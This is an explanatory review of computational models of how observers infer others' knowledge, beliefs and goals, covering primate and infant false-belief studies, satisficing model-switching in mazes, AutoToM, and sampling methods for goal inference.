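Tracking knowledge works best when unseen moves are rare and the actor seldom or moderately often sees the item go into a box. It also becomes more attractive as the number of boxes grows, because there are more possible beliefs to record. If half of all rounds include an unseen move and the actor sees the item go in 20% of the time, only observers with very little capacity do best by tracking knowledge, and they barely outperform an observer with no capacity.

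Where unseen moves are rare, even observers with plenty of capacity mostly note whether the actor knows, and record the actor's belief only after an unseen move. In the main example, this takes about 0.8 bits, compared with 1.04 for recording every belief, and the predictions are just as good.

Adults may do something similar. In experiments that Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite, people said what someone knows at least as quickly as they said what someone believes. This suggests that they don't first work out the belief and then check whether it is true. Westra and Nagel describe the same habit in conversation. Someone who asks a colleague when tomorrow's meeting starts normally takes the answer as fact, and wonders what the colleague has in mind only if the answer is implausible, such as five in the morning.

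However, recording only that an actor is ignorant leaves out partial knowledge. For example, an actor may know that the item is in the first or second box but not which one. An observer who has only marked the actor as ignorant will think the actor is as likely to visit the third box as either of the other two. The simulations include no actors with partial knowledge, so they can't show how often a more detailed record would be worth the extra bits.

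### Children, apes and monkeys

The observer with capacity 0.5 makes several of the mistakes that nonhuman primates make. In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (2008), Kaminski, Call and Tomasello had chimpanzees and six-year-old children play similar competitive games against a member of their own species. The children took account of both ignorance and false beliefs, while the chimpanzees took account only of ignorance. The observer's mistakes are most like those of the primates when a belief is accidentally true. Chimpanzees in that research, and rhesus macaques in *Do Non-human Primates Really Represent Others' Ignorance?* (2019), failed to predict reliably what another individual would do after an object had left its place and returned without that individual seeing it move, although they succeeded when the individual knew where the object was.

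The way primates fail false-belief tasks is also consistent with tracking knowledge instead of belief. In research by Amanda Royka and colleagues, primates watching someone with a false belief found every outcome equally surprising, even a reach into a box that had never held the item. If they had expected the person to share their own knowledge, any reach except the one to the item's real location would have surprised them.

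Children under four fail differently, typically saying that Sally will look where the ball really is. The simulated observer favors that answer only slightly, and Quillien and Taylor-Davies acknowledge that this bias is probably too small to explain the children's answers. Their model can't easily produce a larger bias, because tracking knowledge is optimal mainly where ignorance is common. Ignorant actors often go to the wrong box, so an observer in those conditions would lose accuracy by always expecting them to find the item. The model also leaves out other sources of difficulty, such as understanding the experimenter's question.

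Researchers also disagree about whether non-human primates attribute beliefs. In *Knowledge before belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021) concluded from a wide review that these primates attribute knowledge but not belief. But great apes have passed some false-belief tests, including one that measured where they looked. Quillien and Taylor-Davies speculate that apes succeed more often than monkeys because they can process more information. *Knowledge before belief in non-human primates* (2026) argues that the evidence fits belief attribution better than the view that primates track only knowledge, and questions whether attributing beliefs takes as much effort as others suppose.

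The arithmetic of the box task gives that doubt some support, since an observer needs only about 0.1 bits more to handle all four situations than to track knowledge alone. But bits measure how much the observer records, not the effort of keeping two conflicting pictures of the world apart, and the limit C doesn't cover the work of turning the record into a prediction. In a preliminary analysis, Quillien and Taylor-Davies found that making the prediction also takes more computation for an observer who tracks beliefs.

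The match with primates is also weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The chimpanzee and macaque results came out years before the model, and nobody has measured a macaque's capacity in this task to check whether it falls in the range where tracking knowledge is optimal. Researchers could test the model's prediction that signs of belief tracking should be more common in species that can process more information, even among close relatives.

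### From predicting actions to inferring wants

The actor in these simulations always wants the item, so the observers never have to infer what the actor wants. The closest they come is in a set of extra simulations, where they see which box the actor chooses and must infer where the item is. The observer with capacity 0.5 does this almost as well as possible. It trusts actors who know the location and learns nothing from those who are ignorant or whose information is out of date. Quillien and Taylor-Davies name inferring goals as a next step.

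An invented example shows how the same shortcuts could affect that inference. A woman sees someone put an apple in the left box and a pear in the right one. While she is out of the room, someone swaps them. She comes back and walks to the left box, which now holds the pear. Three observers see all of this. Each initially thinks she is equally likely to want either fruit, and assumes that someone who has a location in mind for the fruit she wants goes to that box 90% of the time.

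The first observer tracks her beliefs. She thinks the apple is on the left, so she would go left with probability 0.9 if she wanted the apple and 0.1 if she wanted the pear. The probability that she wants the apple is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The second observer tracks only her knowledge. She doesn't know where either fruit is, so this observer expects her to go left half the time whichever fruit she wants, and the probability that she wants the pear stays at 0.5. The third observer assumes that she knows whatever the observer knows. The left box holds the pear, so the same calculation gives a probability of 0.9.

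The second observer has learned nothing, while the third has reached a false conclusion that more evidence of the same kind would strengthen. If the same thing happened on three separate days and she wanted the same fruit each time, the third observer would be more than 99.8% sure of the wrong fruit. Its mistake is like that of the children who expect Sally to go straight to the ball. The observer assumes the woman knows what it knows, which is a different error from assuming she shares its tastes.

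The harm this does depends on how often such swaps happen. If they happen in one round in twenty, and she always sees where the fruit goes at first, the first observer guesses her goal correctly 90% of the time, the second 88% and the third 86%. An observer could reasonably accept that loss of accuracy to save computation. But the third observer's extra errors fall on people who have missed a change, such as someone back from a long absence, and it guesses their goals wrongly nine times out of ten.

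The third observer, like the overconfident observer at the street corner, has little reason to check. It expects a truthful answer from the woman to raise its chance of being right by only 0.1, when the real gain after a swap would be 0.9. The second observer expects a gain of 0.5. An observer that tracks knowledge can at least recognise when the person's behaviour is poor evidence of what she wants.

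Tracking knowledge also has a weakness, which mirrors the accidentally true belief in the box task. If someone swaps the fruit and then swaps it back, the woman's belief is correct again, and her walk to the left box is good evidence that she wants the apple. The second observer remains at 0.5, while the other two reach 0.9.

Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2010) ran an experiment with nearly the same structure in *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication*. An adult put two unfamiliar objects in two separate boxes and left, and a second adult secretly swapped them. The first adult came back, pointed at one of the closed boxes, opened both and asked the infant for the object she had been talking about. Across three versions, 28 of 36 infants chose the object she had originally put in that box, which was now in the other one. When the first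 adult had watched the swap, 20 of 24 infants chose the object that was now in the box she pointed at.

Infants who tracked only what the experimenter knew should have split about evenly between the boxes after the unseen swap, and infants who assumed that she knew about the swap should have chosen the box she pointed at. The infants tended to choose the other box, and Southgate and colleagues conclude that they took her false belief into account. Southgate and colleagues found it hard to see how a simpler rule, that people who haven't seen what happened get things wrong, would lead infants to that box. But with only two boxes, an infant who thinks she is pointing at the wrong one has just one other to choose. A third box would distinguish the two explanations, because infants using the rule would still have two boxes to choose from, and only infants who tracked her belief would know which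 one held the object she meant.

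## Starting with a simple model of a person and changing it when surprised

An observer can decide how much of a person's mind to model as it goes. It can begin by assuming that the person knows everything relevant and infer only the goal, then consider mistaken or missing beliefs if the person does something the simple model can't explain. That way, it does the extra computation only for people whose behavior surprises it.

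Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, tested this idea on people finding their way through mazes. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

### The maze study

Pöppel and Kopp recruited 122 people online and collected 687 completed paths through six small mazes. Each maze had four possible exits in different colours. In the first condition, participants saw the whole maze with a single exit marked. In the second, they also saw the whole maze but had to find the exit of a particular colour, and all four exits looked alike until one came into view. In the third, they saw where their exit was but could see only the part of the maze within three squares of them.

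What people could see greatly affected how directly they moved. When everything was visible, more than 83% of paths were at most 20% longer than the shortest route, compared with about 32% when the maze was hidden and below 8% when people had to search for the right exit.

The full model allows for four goals, 24 beliefs about which exit is which, and either knowing or not knowing the layout, for a total of 192 combinations. Even this is a drastic simplification, since a grid of 260 squares allows about 1.85 × 10⁷⁸ arrangements of walls. Pöppel and Kopp avoided modeling beliefs about all those arrangements by assuming that someone who doesn't know the layout treats every unseen square as open.

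The first of three simpler models assumes that the person knows both the maze and the exits, which leaves only the four goals as possibilities. The second assumes that the person knows the maze but may not know which exit is which, so there are 96 combinations. The third assumes that the person knows the exits but not the maze, which again leaves four possibilities. All the models use Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1.5.

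The switching observer starts with the simplest model, in which the person knows everything. After each action it adds to a running total of surprise:

surprise = −log P(action)

P(action) is the probability the current model assigned to the action the person took. With natural logarithms, an action with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. When the total passes 20, the observer works out how well each of the three simpler models would have predicted the whole path so far, without ever running the full model. It continues with the best of the three, which may be the one it already had, and raises the threshold by half, first to 30, then to 45, and so on.

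The table gives each model's average surprise per path, where lower is better, and its average computing time.

| Model | All paths | Everything visible | Right exit unknown | Maze hidden | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 43.7 | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 33.2 |
| Person knows maze and exits | 47.8 | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 1.2 |
| Person knows maze only | 49.0 | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 1.5 |
| Person knows exits only | 45.6 | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 1.4 |
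| Switching | 34.2 | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 2.6 |

Switching was about 13 times as fast as the full model and had the lowest average error in every condition. Almost all of its advantage in accuracy came from two conditions, because it only tied with the full model when people were searching for the right exit. Results varied a lot between paths, but switching did at least as well as the full model on 85% of them.

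However, the score of 34.2 makes the method look better than it would be in real time. It measures surprise under the observer's final model over the whole path, including the steps before the observer adopted that model. On one path the observer switched at step 34. An assistant working in real time would already have made 34 steps' worth of poorer predictions, and may have acted on them. The score therefore measures how well switching explains a finished path, which is easier than predicting one as it unfolds.

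### How fewer possibilities can predict better

Pöppel and Kopp explain that the full model does worse than the simpler models it contains because it has to spread its predictions over more possibilities. For long stretches of a path, it can't rule out enough combinations of goals and beliefs to favour any particular next step.

In a smaller invented example, a corridor has a red exit at its left end and a blue one at its right end. A woman wants one of the colours, and at each step she has a 0.9 probability of moving towards the exit she has in mind. She takes four steps to the left.

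An observer who assumes that she knows which exit is which expects her first step to be to the left with probability 0.5. That step makes red more likely to be her goal, so the observer gives the next step left a probability of 0.82, and the two after that about 0.89 and 0.90. The total surprise over the four steps is 1.11.

An observer built like the study's full model allows that she may have the colours the wrong way round. It estimates what she wants separately from what she believes, and revises its estimate of her beliefs only when an exit comes into view. Her steps to the left fit both someone who wants red and thinks red is on the left and someone who wants blue and thinks blue is on the left, equally well. Neither colour becomes more likely to be the one she wants, so this observer gives every step a probability of 0.5, and its total surprise is 2.77.

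The extra possibilities alone don't cause this. If the observer kept each goal paired with a belief, both remaining pairs would predict another step to the left, and its total surprise would be 1.11, the same as the simple observer's.

The same argument limits how much the extra possibilities could have hurt the full model's predictions in the mazes. The simplest model's assumptions are one of 48 combinations of beliefs in the full model (24 for the exits times two for the layout). If the full model had tracked goals and beliefs together, starting from equal probabilities, its surprise could not have exceeded the simplest model's by more than the logarithm of 48, about 3.9. The actual gap with everything visible was 15.3, so most of it must come from the way the full model updates. The study is good evidence that switching saves time, but weaker evidence that it predicts better than a full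 model that updates properly.

An observer can also predict the woman's steps correctly without knowing what she wants. After four steps, the simple observer is more than 99.9% sure that she wants the red exit, while the observer who pairs goals with beliefs still gives each colour a probability of 0.5. Both observers predict her next step equally well. But if she is wrong about which exit is which colour, the simple observer has misread her goal and can't tell until she reaches the red exit and turns back.

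### Slow to reconsider

Raising the threshold keeps the observer from switching back and forth when someone's behaviour is hard to explain, as Pöppel and Kopp noted in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind for Explaining Behavior* (2018), an earlier version of the study. But a higher threshold also makes the observer slower to revise its view.

Suppose none of the available models fits, and the current one gives each action a probability of only 0.1. The observer re-evaluates after 9 actions, then after 14, 20, 30 and 44. If the person's beliefs change just after the thirtieth action, she can surprise the observer 13 more times before it re-evaluates again.

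Even then, the comparison covers the whole path, so old behaviour can outweigh new. If one model has been better by 0.5 per step for 40 steps, another model that is better by the same amount from then on needs 40 more steps to catch up. So people who learn something along the way are especially easy to misread. Pöppel and Kopp suggest that it might help to add a constant to the threshold instead of multiplying it, and to compare the models only on the actions that caused surprise.

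The observer can also make the opposite error and re-evaluate when the person has done nothing odd. When two routes are equally good, even a perfect planner's next step gets a probability of at most 0.5, which adds at least 0.69 to the total, so twenty-nine such steps trigger a re-evaluation. Pöppel and Kopp therefore tried a second measure, log(1 + P_max − P(action)), where P_max is the probability of the most likely action. It adds nothing when the person takes that action, but the observer has to evaluate every available action to find P_max. Switching still did at least as well as the full model on 73% of paths by this measure.

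Pöppel and Kopp set the starting threshold for surprise by hand. Given the value of computation, an observer about to do something irreversible should reconsider after much less surprise. Pöppel and Kopp also suggest adapting the threshold to the situation, but the version they tested doesn't do this.

### Misreadings that cause no surprise

A more serious problem is that a wrong model of a person can predict the same behaviour as the right one. In three of the twelve maze layouts, heading straight for the exit was close to the best route. People who couldn't see those mazes took only 14% to 22% more steps than necessary, and the observer re-evaluated less than once per path on average. In one of the three, the model of someone who doesn't know the maze gave the best predictions for people who could see all of it. This does no harm if the observer only needs to predict the next step, but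 a helper deciding whether to offer someone directions needs to know whether that person can find the way alone.

Misreadings of what someone wants can persist in the same way. Suppose an AI assistant that books meeting rooms notices that a woman takes the stairs every morning. It concludes that she wants exercise and starts booking her rooms on high floors. In fact she takes the stairs because she thinks the lift is still out of order, as it was when she joined the company. Under either explanation, the probability that she takes the stairs on a given morning is 0.95. After 100 mornings the assistant's total surprise is about 5, far below a threshold of 20. A re-evaluation wouldn't help, because the two explanations would score the same.

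To tell the two explanations apart, the assistant needs a situation in which they predict different actions. More ordinary mornings won't help, just as the hundred visits to the bakery didn't. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) choose situations by their expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty from observing the person's behaviour there. Another ordinary morning has an expected gain of zero. A sign announcing that the lift works would leave the probability that she takes the stairs at 0.95 if she wants exercise and cut it to 0.05 if she doesn't. If the assistant initially considers both explanations equally likely, the expected gain from observing her with the sign in place is about 0.71 bits, out of a possible 1.

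Dubey and colleagues used this method to infer how far ahead simulated people plan and how much they remember, not what they want. They found that no single task was best for every purpose. The method also works only if the observer has already thought of the right explanation. An assistant that never considered that the person might be mistaken about the lift would see no reason to put up the sign. Inferring values is harder still, because theorists have proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what people value from how well they pursue it.

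### Systems that choose their own variables

Pöppel and Kopp wrote their simple models by hand, and each new kind of situation would need new ones. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build the models instead. It answers questions about what someone in a story or video wants, believes or will do. The language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, picks out the relevant facts and proposes which mental variables to include, which can be the person's goal, observations, beliefs, and beliefs about what is in someone else's mind. It also suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities linking the variables to one another and to behaviour. AutoToM then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

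To decide how many variables to include, AutoToM gives each candidate model a score:

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain the answer is. It is zero when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two are equally likely. AutoToM starts with the last moment of the story and adds whichever variable raises the score most, repeating this until no variable raises it. If the score is still below −0.693, AutoToM includes the moment before and tries again.

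In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. A model with only her observations and beliefs puts the probability at 0.50 and has a score of −0.733, just under the threshold. AutoToM then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, which makes her actions evidence of what she believes. The probability rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195.

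The threshold is lenient. With three mental variables and two possible answers, AutoToM can stop once one answer reaches a probability of about 0.67.

Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 82.4% correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 74.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the best reasoning model tested. Those models are well out of date, so these results don't show whether the method would improve on the models of late 2026. Comparing AutoToM with restricted versions of itself is more useful here. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, and a call is one request to the model.

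| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 82.4% | 10,000 | 27 |
| Keeps the variables it first proposes | 77.5% | 9,300 | 24 |
| Always models goal, belief and observation | 72.6% | 13,100 | 30 |
| Uses only the last moment | 69.1% | 6,700 | 16 |
| Uses every moment | 77.9% | 19,000 | 47 |

Adding variables when the answer is uncertain raises accuracy by five percentage points and uses about 700 more tokens. Using every moment nearly doubles the tokens and lowers accuracy. The difference is largest for questions about long household videos, where using every moment takes 44,500 tokens instead of 8,000 and accuracy falls from 83% to 76%. In one of these videos, a man looking for salmon takes 23 actions, but the last, when he is about to open the microwave, is enough to show that he thinks the salmon is in there. Each extra moment also requires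 more probability estimates from the language model, and errors in them may build up.

The version that always models goal, belief and observation is a less fair test of whether a fuller model does worse, because it leaves out what one person thinks about another's mind. Its largest drop, from 81% to 51%, was on a set of questions that often depend on that. On two sets about one person at a time, it did almost as well as AutoToM.

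On the household videos, AutoToM answered 97% of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 69% of those about goals. Its goal inferences were still useful to a simulated household helper, which had to work out what someone was doing and assist. The helper sped up the tasks by 27.7% with AutoToM, 6.8% with GPT-4o and 6.3% when it picked goals at random.

AutoToM's scoring rule has a weakness that surprise-based switching doesn't. It favors a model that gives a confident answer, whether or not the answer is right, whereas Pöppel and Kopp's observer reconsiders its model when its predictions fail. In the example of the woman who walked to the left box after someone had secretly swapped the apple and the pear, a model that leaves out her beliefs gives a 90% probability that she wants the pear, and a model that includes them gives a 90% probability that she wants the apple. The answers are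 equally confident, but the model with her beliefs scores lower because it has more variables. If AutoToM started without her beliefs, it would keep the wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant variable. It can also assign a variable the wrong value. In another story, an apprentice replaces the peanut butter in a chef's soup with tomato paste, and the chef carries on cooking. AutoToM wrongly inferred that the chef saw the tomato paste, and therefore that he believed the soup contained it. It corrected the answer only after a user pointed out the mistake.

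Two theoretical proposals treat confidence differently. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets one threshold for starting to reason about another person's mind and a separate one for accepting the result. Stronger signals make acceptance more likely and greater complexity makes it less likely, so an agent can investigate what someone believes and still not rely on its conclusion. In *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a failed attempt to work out what someone knows leaves a lasting trace that affects later attempts. The accompanying program shows that the design is coherent and can run, but not that it reads people accurately. Such a trace would not help the assistant that misread the woman on the stairs, because the assistant does not know that its attempt failed.

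## Considering only a few goals and a few paths

In the mazes, every observer had the same four exits to choose from. Outside an experiment, nobody gives the observer a list of possible goals. A neighbour who carries a ladder into the garden may want to pick apples, clean a gutter, rescue a cat or do any number of other things. An observer can reduce the work by considering only a few goals or only a few paths to each goal, and these two shortcuts lead to different kinds of mistake.

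### Proposing goals and checking them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an observer for the lettered blocks that never goes through the whole list of words. It relies on knowing which things usually go together. Someone who has boiled a kettle probably wants a hot drink, and someone who has put "n" on top of "g" may be spelling "song". The observer keeps at most N words under consideration and does four things after each move:

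1. It proposes N new words by completing partial words, using statistics about which letters tend to follow which. It starts with the tower the person has just added to. If that doesn't look like part of a word, it considers whether the person was trying to reach a block underneath, and failing that it picks another tower.
2. It simulates how someone spelling each new word would have planned and moved from the start.
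3. It gives each new word a weight, which is the probability of the word and the observed moves together, divided by the probability of proposing that word. It multiplies the weight of each older word by the probability of the latest move.
4. It draws N words from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, merges any duplicates and discards the rest.

Statisticians call this kind of method a particle filter. The division in the third step keeps a word from gaining an advantage just because it comes to mind easily.

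Suppose "ink" stands on the table, the observer has proposed "pink", and the person puts "t" on top of "p". Someone spelling "pink" would have to take the "t" off, so putting it there adds two moves. If the goal is "pink" and β is 1, this move is exp(−2), or about 0.14, times as probable as putting "p" straight onto "ink". "Pink" therefore loses most of its weight, and the observer will probably drop it. An observer that only completed partial words would keep proposing "pink", because "ink" is still there.

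### What people guessed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 100 US participants animations of someone stacking blocks. Each participant saw eight of the 16 scenarios. The animation paused several times so that participants could type in as many word guesses as they liked and remove old ones. A correct word earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, which discouraged long lists.

There were four kinds of scenarios. In the first, completing partial words was enough. The second included moves like the "t" on "p", which made an obvious guess irrational. The third began with moves that suggested the wrong word, and the fourth used words people rarely think of, such as "chump".

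The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of guesses by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. Identical guesses have an overlap of 1. If one group is certain of "pink" and another is split evenly between "pink" and "ink", the overlap is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. The table shows how closely each method matched people's average guesses, with N set to 2 for both sampling methods. The last column shows how closely two random halves of the participants matched each other.

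| Scenarios | Exact inference | Proposals without checking | Proposals with checking | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Completing words is enough | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Some obvious guesses are irrational | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Early moves mislead | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Uncommon words | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Exact inference considered every word that the blocks could spell, up to 807 of them. Checked proposals matched people better than exact inference did in all four kinds of scenario, and raising N from 2 to 50 left the overall overlap at about 0.34. The advantage is modest, and the sampler had more adjustable settings, which the researchers tuned to maximise the overlap. But checked proposals also beat unchecked ones at almost every setting they tried. With N at 2, the sampler came closest to reproducing how much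 people's guesses varied, which suggests that each person was considering only a few words at a time.

### How early clues hold on

In one of the misleading scenarios, the word was "mother", but the first moves suggested "tom", "atom" or "custom". After eight moves, "atom" was still people's most common guess and "mother" was only fourth. The unchecked proposals method was already producing "her", "other" and "mother", because it keeps no record of its earlier guesses.

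Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe people's guesses here as sticky. However, exact inference also ranked "tom", "atom" and "custom" highest after eight moves, so much of this persistence was a reasonable response to the evidence. The stickiness was clearer at the last pause, when most people favoured "mother" but "custom" was still among their five most common guesses. It was no longer in the top five for exact inference or the sampler.

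The sampler moves away from early guesses more easily when N is large, because it proposes many new words after every move. People may look for new ideas only occasionally, perhaps when their current ones stop working. The experiment may also understate how strongly people hold on to their early guesses. The researchers excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participants had added guesses without removing any. They treated this as a failure to follow the instructions, but some of those participants may have been holding on to their first ideas.

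### When checking is worth the effort

Simulating plans takes far longer than completing words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues timed the methods on a laptop:

| Method | Seconds per move | Average probability given to the right word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Checked proposals, N = 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Checked proposals, N = 10 | 0.26 | 0.178 | 0.095 |
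| Checked proposals, N = 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Unchecked proposals, N = 10 | 0.0008 | 0.139 | 0.073 |

With N at 10, checking raises the probability of the right word by 0.039 and takes about 0.26 seconds per move, or 2.6 seconds over ten moves. If a right answer is worth one point, checking is worthwhile only if each second of computing subtracts less than 0.039 / 2.6, or 0.015 points. The paper's own analysis also finds that checking is worthwhile for a wide range of penalties, up to a limit. People probably do check, because they earned more than any version of the unchecked method when obvious guesses were irrational.

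Larger values of N hardly change the average, but they reduce the variation between runs, which matters to a person who relies on a single run.

A sampler can beat exact inference because exact inference is exact only under its own assumptions about which words are likely and how people plan. The experimenters chose the words themselves, so their choices may not have matched those assumptions. The sampler's bias towards words that complete what is already on the table probably helped in these scenarios.

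### Working backwards from a snapshot

Sometimes the observer sees no actions. For example, the observer might have to infer where a woman is going from a photograph of her halfway along a street. To use inverse planning, the observer has to consider both where she might have come from and where she might be heading.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, calculate the probability of a snapshot x, given a goal g, by adding up all the paths that pass through x:

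P(x | g) = Σ P(path | g) × 1 / (length of path)

P(path | g) includes the probability of starting where the path starts. Dividing by length reflects the assumption that the snapshot was equally likely to be taken at any point on the path, since x makes up a smaller share of a longer path.

An observer can't add up all the paths because there are too many, so it has to sample them. The obvious method is to pick a starting point, simulate a walk to the goal and check whether it passes through x. The observer has to throw away most walks because they don't. In earlier work, Michael Lopez-Brau and colleagues sampled more than 300,000 walks per goal on a grid of only 7 by 7 squares.

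Chandra and colleagues start at x instead, so every sampled path is usable. They simulate the rest of the journey forwards to the goal. They trace the earlier part backwards one step at a time, favouring previous positions from which someone with that goal would probably have moved to the current one. The method comes from computer graphics, where programs that draw lit scenes follow rays from the camera back to the lamps because most rays from a lamp never reach the camera.

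Favouring likely steps would distort the result, so the algorithm divides each path's contribution by the probability of having chosen those steps. A path could also extend back indefinitely, so at each step the algorithm stops at random, say with probability one in four, and takes its current position as the starting point. It makes a similar correction for this: a path that stops at the first opportunity counts four times, to make up for the three in four that continue. With these corrections, the estimate of P(x | g) is right on average, however few paths the observer samples.

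When the possible starting points are rare, backward paths may never reach one. The algorithm can then store some forward walks from known starting points and join a backward path to a forward walk where the two meet. It also plans only from positions that come up, instead of working out the best move from every position in advance.

Chandra and colleagues used ten samples per goal, 30,000 times fewer than the earlier work. That ratio overstates the saving on the simplest task. They measured error as the share of probability that an estimate puts on the wrong goals, compared with an estimate from 1,000 samples of their own method. On the grid with two entrances, the new method had an error of 0.026 with ten samples, and the old method had an error of 0.063. Halving a sampling error usually takes four times as many samples, so the old method would have needed about 60 to match the new one.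 The saving is much greater on harder tasks, where the old method sometimes found no usable path in 1,000 attempts.

They compared the model with people's judgements in three studies, each with 200 participants:

| Task | What participants judged | Error with ten samples, old method | Error with ten samples, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure on a grid with three gems | Which gem it wanted | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
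| A figure that needs keys to open doors in front of the gems | Which gem it wanted | 0.38 to 0.41 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Six lettered blocks left behind by someone who was interrupted | Which blocks the person had touched | 0.99 | 0.36 |

The model's answers correlated strongly with people's in all three. For example, people who saw the figure next to a green key inferred that it wanted the gem behind the green door, and so did the model. An error of 0.36 on the blocks is still large, though, so ten samples are not always enough. Chandra and colleagues also left out some snapshots that confused participants, in which the figure stood where it had no sensible reason to be. A model of efficient paths would have the most trouble with those snapshots.

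Any accurate method would give similar answers, so the match doesn't show that people trace paths backwards. Chandra and colleagues suggest tracking people's eye movements to find out whether they do.

### Paths that are easy to foresee

People may save effort on paths less carefully, by considering only those that are easy to imagine. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, give the example of a robot that wants to open either an orange or a green door. It must first assemble a key of the same colour from three parts, and there are several copies of each part. The robot collects parts by a route that isn't the shortest way to make the orange key, so full inverse planning favours the green door. But it is easy to see how the robot could finish the orange key from where it is now, and people often infer that it wants the orange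 door.

Nakahashi and Yamada modeled this bias. Their model multiplies how sensible a whole plan is by how easily an observer could foresee the plan from the person's current position. The second factor shrinks exponentially with the distance left to travel. With their parameter setting, six extra steps reduce it by a factor of 20.

The researchers tested the model on 47 adults in Japan, who watched part of an agent's route in nine tasks and rated four products it might be making. The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the average ratings, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning. The researchers had arranged the parts so that the two models would disagree, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary situations. A few participants matched full inverse planning better.

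Full inverse planning also fitted worse when the agent had more kinds of part left to collect, and therefore more possible routes (the correlation between fit and kinds left was −0.71). This is some evidence that people simplify more as tasks become more complex, but only three of the nine tasks left more than one kind of part to collect. The biased model fitted about equally well throughout, so people may use the same shortcut in every task, and it may lead them further from full inverse planning when more routes are open.

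Unlike Chandra and colleagues' algorithm, someone with this bias doesn't correct for having favoured certain paths, so imagining more paths of the same kind wouldn't remove the error. The error harms anyone pursuing a goal by a route that an onlooker wouldn't think of.

### Random errors and missing goals

The corrections in the backward method make its errors random, so estimates of P(x | g) that are too high and too low average out. The posterior can still be biased, because it divides one estimate by a sum of estimates. Suppose two goals are equally likely beforehand and both give the snapshot a probability of 0.1. The observer knows this exactly for the first goal, but each sample for the second gives either 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. With a single sample, the second goal's posterior is either 0 or 2/3, which averages 0.33 instead of 0.5. With ten samples the average is 0.49, and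 more samples bring it closer to 0.5.

An observer gives zero probability to any goal it never considers, no matter how many paths it samples. Chandra and colleagues avoid this by going through every possible goal, which would take 8,070 samples for 807 words at ten samples per word. They suggest sampling goals as well as paths, which would bring back the risk of leaving a goal out.

Corrections help only with goals that the observer has some chance of proposing. Suppose "jump" and "chump" fit the moves equally well, but the observer proposes "jump" nine times out of ten. When "chump" is proposed, dividing by its low proposal probability gives it nine times the weight of "jump", which makes up for its rarity over many runs. But an observer that makes only two proposals will miss it 81% of the time. In the real "chump" scenario, most people didn't think of the word until the last pause, and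 the sampler with N at 2 didn't propose it until then either. Exact inference gave it substantial probability two moves earlier.

If an observer never considers the right goal, more evidence can make it more confident of a wrong one. Imagine an assistant that sees a woman searching for trains and hotels in another town. It considers only a business trip and a holiday, but she is going to visit a sick parent. Each search has a probability of 0.5 given the real reason, 0.3 given a business trip and 0.1 given a holiday. If the assistant starts out thinking business and holiday equally likely, after five searches it puts the odds at 243 to 1 and is 99.6% sure that she is travelling for work. Yet those five searches were about 13 times more likely given the real reason than given a business trip.

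The running total of surprise from the maze study could reveal the problem, but slowly. Each search adds about 1.2, so reaching a threshold of 20 takes 17 searches. The assistant would then need to think of a new goal, whereas Pöppel and Kopp's observer could switch to another model it already had.

### Language models as a source of goals

Language models can suggest not only words, as letter statistics can, but also reasons for travelling. Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to propose goals or preferences, which the system then weighs against the person's behaviour.

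The method of weighing hypotheses makes a large difference even when the hypotheses are the same. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about someone's taste in restaurants. The person walked far enough to see that the Japanese restaurant was closed, then went back to the Chinese one, which suggests that they preferred Japanese food, with Chinese second. This ranking got a probability of 48% when GPT-4o estimated how likely each move was under each hypothesis and the estimates were combined using Bayes' rule. When GPT-4o judged the same 20 hypotheses directly, the ranking got 1%.

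In another test, a simulated woman, Alice, chose four meals. She ate Thai food once, and the other three times illness or a lack of options led her to eat something else. The weighing method gave Thai and Indian food, two of her real preferences, a probability of 0.37. GPT-4o alone gave them 0.05 and mostly concluded that she liked plain or comforting food. This is only one invented case, but it involves a preference that lasts across several situations.

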